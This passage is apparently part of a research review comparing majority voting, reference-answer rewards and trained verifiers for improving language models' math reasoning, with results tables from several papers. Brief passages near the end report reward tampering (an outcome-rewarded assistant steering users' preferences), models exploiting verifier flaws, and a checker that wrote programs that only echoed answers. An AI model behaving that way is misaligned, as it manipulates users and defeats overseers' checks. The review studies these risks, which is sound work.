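where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards that all the chains for that question received. Training makes chains with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Ignoring the format reward, suppose that one of the 16 chains is correct and six share the same wrong answer. With a reference answer, the correct chain gets an advantage of 3.9 and each of the others −0.26. The rare success therefore has a strong influence, whereas in fine-tuning it would be one chain among thousands. If the majority answer set the reward, each of the six wrong chains would get 1.3 and the correct one −0.77, so training would push the model away from the solution.

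If all 16 chains are right or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. Checking answers therefore has the same limit in reinforcement learning as in fine-tuning, because the model must sometimes succeed by itself. But it does prevent a failure that ruined some runs with majority-vote rewards, since a model that gives the same answer to every question now gets almost no reward.

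DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Its single-chain accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 chains raised that to 86.7%. Its chains grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, although none of this was explicitly rewarded. The chains were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the main model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of more readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. It also used the older method, rejection sampling and fine-tuning, between two stages of reinforcement learning.

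### Votes for questions without answers

Reference answers exist only for questions somebody has already solved. When a model writes new questions, voting is still an easy way to label them, as in the experiment with PaLM's own questions. Huang and colleagues planned to combine data from their method with existing labelled data, and Prasad and colleagues later mixed voted and reference labels when they trained Llama 3.

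*Key-Point-Driven Data Synthesis with its Enhancement on Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) uses votes as quality control for generated math problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a vote decides which answer to accept. Comparing answers as text would split the vote between 0.5 and 1/2, so the researchers used algebra software to recognize equal answers in different forms. For problems with several parts, they held a separate vote on each part, and they discarded problems with more than three parts.

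A more surprising result is that a judge trained on majority answers did better than one trained on known correct answers. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trains a model to judge answers to questions about images, using pairs of answers in which one is preferred. For questions with short answers, the researchers sampled 16 responses, took the majority answer as the preferred one and picked a different answer at random as the other. For comparison, they also built pairs using the correct answers that came with the datasets. Training on majority answers improved results over training on correct answers by an average of 8.6% on one test of reasoning and 9.5% on one of questions about images.

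Correct labels can hardly be worse than partly wrong ones, so the likely reason is that the majority vote produced more training pairs in every round, since it doesn't require the model to have found the correct answer. The researchers also note this efficiency, and add that the method could extend to any collection of images, using generated questions without known answers. However, the questions tested here came from existing datasets, and a model's votes may be less reliable on questions it has made up.

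*Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that majority voting needs answers that can match exactly. Filtering by known answers has nearly the same restriction, because a program must be able to compare the model's answer with the correct one. Tests extend the check to code, where two correct programs may share hardly any lines, but neither voting nor filtering by known answers can score an essay or a mathematical proof written in ordinary language.

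## Trained verifiers and the reasons for the shift to them

Checking answers directly requires a reference answer for every question. A verifier, a model trained to score solutions, learns from questions with known answers and can then score solutions to questions that have no reference answer. OpenAI researchers trained verifiers for GSM8K in 2021, a year before Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM on its own majority answers.

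### How a verifier learns

Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the human-written GSM8K solutions. It wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one correct or incorrect by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these marks from the problem and the solution. For a test problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one with the highest verifier score.

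A 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that wrote one solution per problem. The verifier therefore improved results about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size, although the generator had to write 100 solutions for each answer. Cobbe and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the generator after two passes over the data because its solutions became too similar after that, and a verifier can only pick a correct solution if the generator has written one.

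Cobbe and colleagues also found that the verifier didn't help when there were few training problems, probably because it memorized the correct answers instead of learning to recognize good reasoning. Accuracy improved as the generator wrote more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell. The researchers attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. If 2% of wrong solutions get a near-perfect score, the chance of finding at least one of these is 64% among 50 wrong solutions and 98% among 200. Taking a majority vote among the highest-scoring solutions reduced the problem. With 100 solutions, a vote among the top three to five worked best.

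### Votes weighted by a verifier

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, let every solution vote but weighted each vote by its verifier score. For question $x$ and $M$ sampled chains, where chain $r_i$ ends in answer $a_i$, their method picks

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)\, f(x, r_i, a_i),$$

where $f$ is the verifier's estimate of the probability that the chain is correct. If $f$ is the same for every chain, this is an ordinary majority vote.

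Weighting each chain's vote by its verifier score can correct a wrong majority. On question C from the earlier example, 30% of the chains reach the correct answer and 50% reach the same wrong one. If the correct chains score 0.8 on average and the wrong ones 0.4, the correct answer wins 0.24 to 0.20. The verifier doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it scores the correct chains more than five thirds as high as the wrong ones on average.

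In one example, Mark buys three packs of cards for $1,800 each and finds cards worth $6,500 in them. The majority answer for his profit was $6,500, because the reasoning chains that led to it never subtracted the $5,400 he had paid. The weighted vote gave the correct answer, $1,100.

Li and colleagues trained a small language model, DeBERTa, as the verifier, using 1,000 questions with reference answers. They sampled 100 chains per test question from three OpenAI models, using five prompts. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

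| Model | Majority vote | Highest verifier score | Weighted vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |

The verifier alone beat the vote on the weakest model but lost to it by 14 points on the strongest. The weighted vote was best on all three models. A small verifier evidently can't replace the vote when the model is strong, but its scores still improve the vote.

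The 82.3% is almost the same as the 82.1% that Huang and colleagues got from PaLM after fine-tuning. (The abstract by Li and colleagues gives 83.2%, which looks like a transposition of the digits in their tables.) This doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, because the models were different and code-davinci-002 started with a more accurate majority vote. Using five prompts instead of one raised that vote's accuracy by 3.3 points, and the verifier added only another 2.3. Training on majority answers raised the accuracy of PaLM's vote by 7.7 points without any reference answers.

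### Right answers with wrong steps

A verifier trained on final answers learns from some faulty solutions that training treats as correct. At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K. They counted final-answer errors, which are wrong answers, and reasoning errors, which are wrong steps in solutions whose answers are right. For example, one solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct number of face masks.

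To train a verifier on individual steps, they had people read 1,560 of the model's solutions and mark the first major mistake in each. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and every later one as incorrect. They chose only problems that majority voting had answered incorrectly. The table compares three ways of choosing among 96 solutions from the same fine-tuned model, with error rates in percent.

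| Method | Final-answer errors | Reasoning errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Vote weighted by verifier trained on answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Vote weighted by verifier trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Both verifiers cut final-answer errors by about a third and reasoning errors by more than half. The reasoning figures are rough, because raters checked only 200 solutions per method and often disagreed. The majority vote's reasoning-error rate would be 4.8% if both raters had to mark an error for it to count, and 18.0% if one rater's mark were enough. The difference between the two verifiers is too small to mean much.

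A verifier trained only on final answers reduced reasoning errors by a surprising amount. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer and checking the solution against it. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a wrong step is less likely to make the result wrong.

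They also used a verifier to choose training data, which is closer to how Huang and colleagues used votes. Starting from a prompted model, they ran up to five rounds of sampling and fine-tuning. One version kept the solutions that reached the reference answer, as in STaR, and another kept the solution that the answer-trained verifier scored highest. With greedy decoding, the final model got 36.4% of the test problems wrong in the first version and 31.5% in the second. When the verifier also chose among solutions at test time, the reasoning error rates were 12.4% and 5.5%, respectively. So a verifier can be a better filter than the reference answers it learned from, presumably because it also gives low scores to bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

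### Human labels for every step

Step labels had barely improved final answers on GSM8K. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) tried them on the harder MATH problems with far more data, using versions of GPT-4 not yet trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, marking each as positive, negative or neutral and usually stopping at the first negative one. The researchers mostly chose solutions that the latest verifier had scored highly despite a wrong final answer, because these showed the verifier's mistakes.

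The trained verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.60. If one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.06, so a single bad step can give an otherwise convincing solution a low score.

Lightman and colleagues compared this verifier with an answer-trained one and with majority voting, using the same sampled solutions for all three. They sampled 1,860 solutions per problem for MATH and 100 per problem for recent school exams and competitions that the model could not have seen in pretraining. The 500 MATH test problems they held out are now known as MATH-500.

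| Test | Problems | Majority vote | Verifier trained on answers | Verifier trained on steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 500 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All exams and competitions | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The step-trained verifier scored highest on every test, and its lead on MATH grew with the number of solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts its improvement over the answer-trained verifier at about 8%. The answer-trained verifier was not clearly better than voting. It scored lower than voting on all three AP exams and came out ahead overall only because of its results on the AMC competitions.

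The two verifiers had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. The large step-trained verifier supplied the labels in place of human labelers. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from the large verifier than from checking final answers, because the large verifier could reject a solution that reached the right answer by luck. Lightman and colleagues think step labels help because they show where a solution went wrong. On hard problems most solutions contain an error, so marking a whole solution as wrong gives the verifier little to learn from.

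They did not train the model that wrote the solutions. Their comparison shows that a good verifier chooses answers better than a majority vote does, but it does not show that the verifier's choices make better training data.

### Step labels without annotators

In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labelers with extra sampling. To label a step, they had a model finish the solution from that point several times, and they counted the step as good if at least one completion reached the reference answer. They labeled the steps of about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems this way.

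They checked the labels against human ones on 160 steps from GSM8K. With four completions per step, 86% of the labels were right, and more completions made them worse. Suppose a completion that starts from a wrong step still reaches the right answer with probability $q$, by correcting the mistake or by luck. The chance that the wrong step counts as good after $N$ completions is

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

With $q = 0.1$, this is 34% for four completions and 57% for eight. Peiyi Wang and colleagues labelled the training data using eight completions and a different model from the one in the check, so those labels may have been less than 86% accurate.

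Peiyi Wang and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B with reinforcement learning, using the verifier to reward each step. With greedy decoding, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Accuracy reached 81.8% and 31.3% when an answer-trained verifier supplied the reward, and 79.0% and 29.9% when the model was fine-tuned on its own correct solutions. They did not test fine-tuning on majority answers.

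The next table shows what happened when they chose among 256 solutions, before and after this training.

| Mistral-7B | Majority vote | Verifier trained on steps | Weighted vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, before | 83.9 | 87.1 | 86.3 |
| GSM8K, after | 87.4 | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| MATH-500, before | 35.1 | 37.3 | 38.3 |
| MATH-500, after | 42.3 | 41.1 | 43.5 |

The verifier beat the vote on both tests before training, but the vote was better on MATH-500 afterwards. Peiyi Wang and colleagues suggest that the verifier was no longer good enough for the improved model. Training had probably also removed many of the mistakes the verifier could detect, so it missed a larger share of those that remained.

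### Why did research turn to verifiers and answer checks?

The dates don't support the idea that researchers tried majority-vote fine-tuning, found it disappointing and moved on to trained verifiers. Cobbe and colleagues and Li and colleagues published before the PaLM experiment, and Uesato and colleagues published only a month after it. Neither Lightman and colleagues nor Peiyi Wang and colleagues cite it, although both compare their verifiers with majority voting. Huang and colleagues treated the two approaches as compatible, writing that their method could readily use better ways of refining chains, such as the verifier of Li and colleagues.

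Verifiers also weren't clearly better than voting in 2022. Uesato and colleagues list a final-answer error of 45.0% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with the verifier from 2021, and 25.6% for PaLM with a plain vote. Most of that difference probably comes from the models, but a researcher with access to PaLM had no strong reason to give up on voting.

The best-supported explanation is that a vote can't recover a correct answer that is outvoted. Li and colleagues gave this as their reason for adding a verifier. On MATH, the step-trained verifier solved 8.6 percentage points more problems than the vote did using the same solutions. The gap was even larger on CLUTRR, which tests working out family relationships from short stories. With code-davinci-002, the vote was right 43.8% of the time and the verifier 95.9%, so the correct answer was nearly always among the samples. This limit is less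 strict in training, since training PaLM on its own majority answers also improved its vote. The limit may have led researchers to choose other training methods, but this is an inference.

Reasoning chains that reach the majority answer are also known to contain errors. Uesato and colleagues found errors in 11.4% of the voting-selected solutions with correct final answers, and they list 14.0% for PaLM, the model that Huang and colleagues trained. Reducing such errors was a stated aim of Uesato and colleagues' work and of the later work on step labels. But on GSM8K, the step-trained verifier had only 0.7 points fewer final-answer errors than the answer-trained one, so someone who cared only about final answers on easy problems had little reason to pay for step labels.

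Reference answers in mathematics take little work to write. A GSM8K answer is one to four tokens long, Uesato and colleagues estimate, while a worked solution takes hundreds. When a dataset already includes the answers, ignoring them saves no labeling work, and Zhong and colleagues later found that reference answers make somewhat better training labels than majority votes. This probably explains much of the move to answer checks in ReST-EM and DeepSeek-R1, neither of which needed a trained verifier for mathematics. However, no experiment tests this explanation, and it can't account for OpenAI's decision to collect 800,000 human labels.

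A verifier also remains useful after training because it can choose among new solutions, though a simple vote provides most of the measured gain. On GSM8K, the trained Mistral-7B in *Math-Shepherd* scored 84.1% with one solution, 87.4% with a vote and 89.1% with a vote weighted by the verifier, so the verifier added 1.7 of the 5 points gained. In the DeepMind experiment, voting reduced the fine-tuned model's final-answer error by 18.8 points, and the verifier reduced it by another 8.2.

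Stalled later rounds of majority-vote fine-tuning are the weakest explanation for the shift to trained verifiers in 2022 and 2023. The evidence that a second round lowers voted accuracy comes from Prasad and colleagues, who ran their experiments after all of these verifiers had appeared. In the same experiments, voted accuracy on GSM8K also failed to rise in the second round when they used reference answers. The stall may have discouraged people from returning to votes, but it can't have caused the original shift.

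AI safety was another motive, at least for step labels. Uesato and colleagues argue that a system rewarded only for outcomes may learn to tamper with how those outcomes are measured. For example, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction could steer people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead reward each action on its merits, a later change in the user's preferences doesn't increase the reward for the action that caused it. Lightman and colleagues add that step labels favor reasoning that people can follow, and that the safer method was also more accurate in their experiments. These experiments don't test whether step labels prevent manipulation, because school and competition mathematics gives a model no opportunity to manipulate anyone.

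### The costs of a verifier

A vote's main advantage is that it needs no labels. Li and colleagues needed 1,000 reference answers for their verifier, and the automatic step labels in Math-Shepherd also depended on reference answers. The smaller verifiers in the OpenAI experiments learned from a large one, which had learned from people. In a field with neither reference answers nor a stronger model, there is nothing to train a verifier on.

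A verifier can also be too weak for the model it scores. When Peiyi Wang and colleagues used a small verifier to choose among a larger model's solutions, accuracy was lower than with a plain vote. Verifiers may also fail on problems unlike those they were trained on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing step verifiers typically don't generalize to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. Voting doesn't depend on verifier training data, although it is also less reliable on hard problems.

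Training against a verifier makes its errors more dangerous. Sampling more solutions raises the chance that one will fool the verifier, but reinforcement learning makes the model produce such solutions more often. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic flaws in the verifier without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises the same objection and proposes replacing learned step scores with checks a program can run.

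An off-the-shelf verifier doesn't necessarily help either. On GSM8K, Prasad and colleagues got 50.1% accuracy from a single reasoning chain after two rounds of training on such a reward model's choices, compared with 56.7% from majority-vote fine-tuning, even though the reward model had been trained on GSM8K.

### Combining votes with outside evidence

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* keeps the majority vote but gives more weight to answers that a computation supports. For each chain, a second language model writes a Python program to solve the problem. The chain gets $\omega$ votes if the program's output matches its answer, and one vote otherwise. The answer with the most votes then sets the reward, as in ordinary training on majority votes. The main model did best with $\omega = 5$.

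On question C, 32 chains would include about 10 with the correct answer and 16 with the common wrong one. If three of the correct chains pass the check, the correct answer gets 7 + (3 × 5) = 22 votes and wins. But if two of the wrong chains also pass, the wrong answer gets 14 + (2 × 5) = 24 votes and wins.

Such a check has many wrong majorities to correct. A plain vote over 16 chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised for mathematics was wrong on 35% of MATH-500, 51% of a set of AMC problems and 81% of AIME 2024. Weighting the votes reduced these shares only to 34.5%, 48.5% and 79.2%. Training produced somewhat larger gains. The table gives single-chain accuracy.

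| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 |
| Plain votes | 73.0 | 48.9 | 15.8 |
| Votes weighted by the tool check | 74.6 | 50.9 | 20.8 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from plain voting. Weighting the votes added 5 points on AIME, which is about one and a half problems out of 30, but it did better than plain voting in all 15 comparisons across five models and three tests, so the advantage is probably real. Part of it may come from the second model's coding skill, because the gain on AIME shrank to 0.9 points when the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote its own checking programs. Two larger models kept most of the gain when they wrote their own.

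The tool runs the program exactly, but the language model can write the wrong program. For the main model, the check classified 73.2% of chains correctly. Counting only the chains that passed worked less well than giving them extra weight, because it discarded correct chains that had failed. A 0.5-billion-parameter checker gave worse results than plain voting. It often wrote a program that only printed the chain's own answer, which made the check meaningless.

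The clearest benefit came on liar-and-truth-teller puzzles like those Qi and colleagues used. The checker translated each puzzle into formal constraints for a solver. Training on plain votes lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training on votes weighted by the solver's check raised it to 78.5%. The constraints describe these small puzzles completely, so the solver can determine whether an answer is right.

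Many questions have no such tool. Kato, Chu and colleagues (*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, 2026) trained a verifier on a few known answers and used it to filter solutions to many questions without known answers. They started with 200 labelled math problems and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which served as both the generator and the starting point for the verifier. The generator answered 100,000 unlabelled problems. Of the solutions the verifier accepted, they kept the 10% for which its output had the lowest entropy, meaning it was most certain. That left 2,911 solutions for fine-tuning.

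| Training data | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 25.2 |
| 200 labelled problems | 26.6 |
| 200 labelled problems and 2,911 filtered solutions | 30.1 |
| 3,000 labelled problems | 30.6 |

Using the filtered solutions worked almost as well as using 15 times as many labels. But the test had only 500 problems, so the 3.5-point gain over 200 labels amounts to about 17 problems. Kato and colleagues also used 500 labelled validation problems to decide when to stop training, so the method used 700 known answers instead of 200. The comparison doesn't include a majority vote, so it doesn't show whether the 200 labels made a better filter than agreement between the model's own answers would have.
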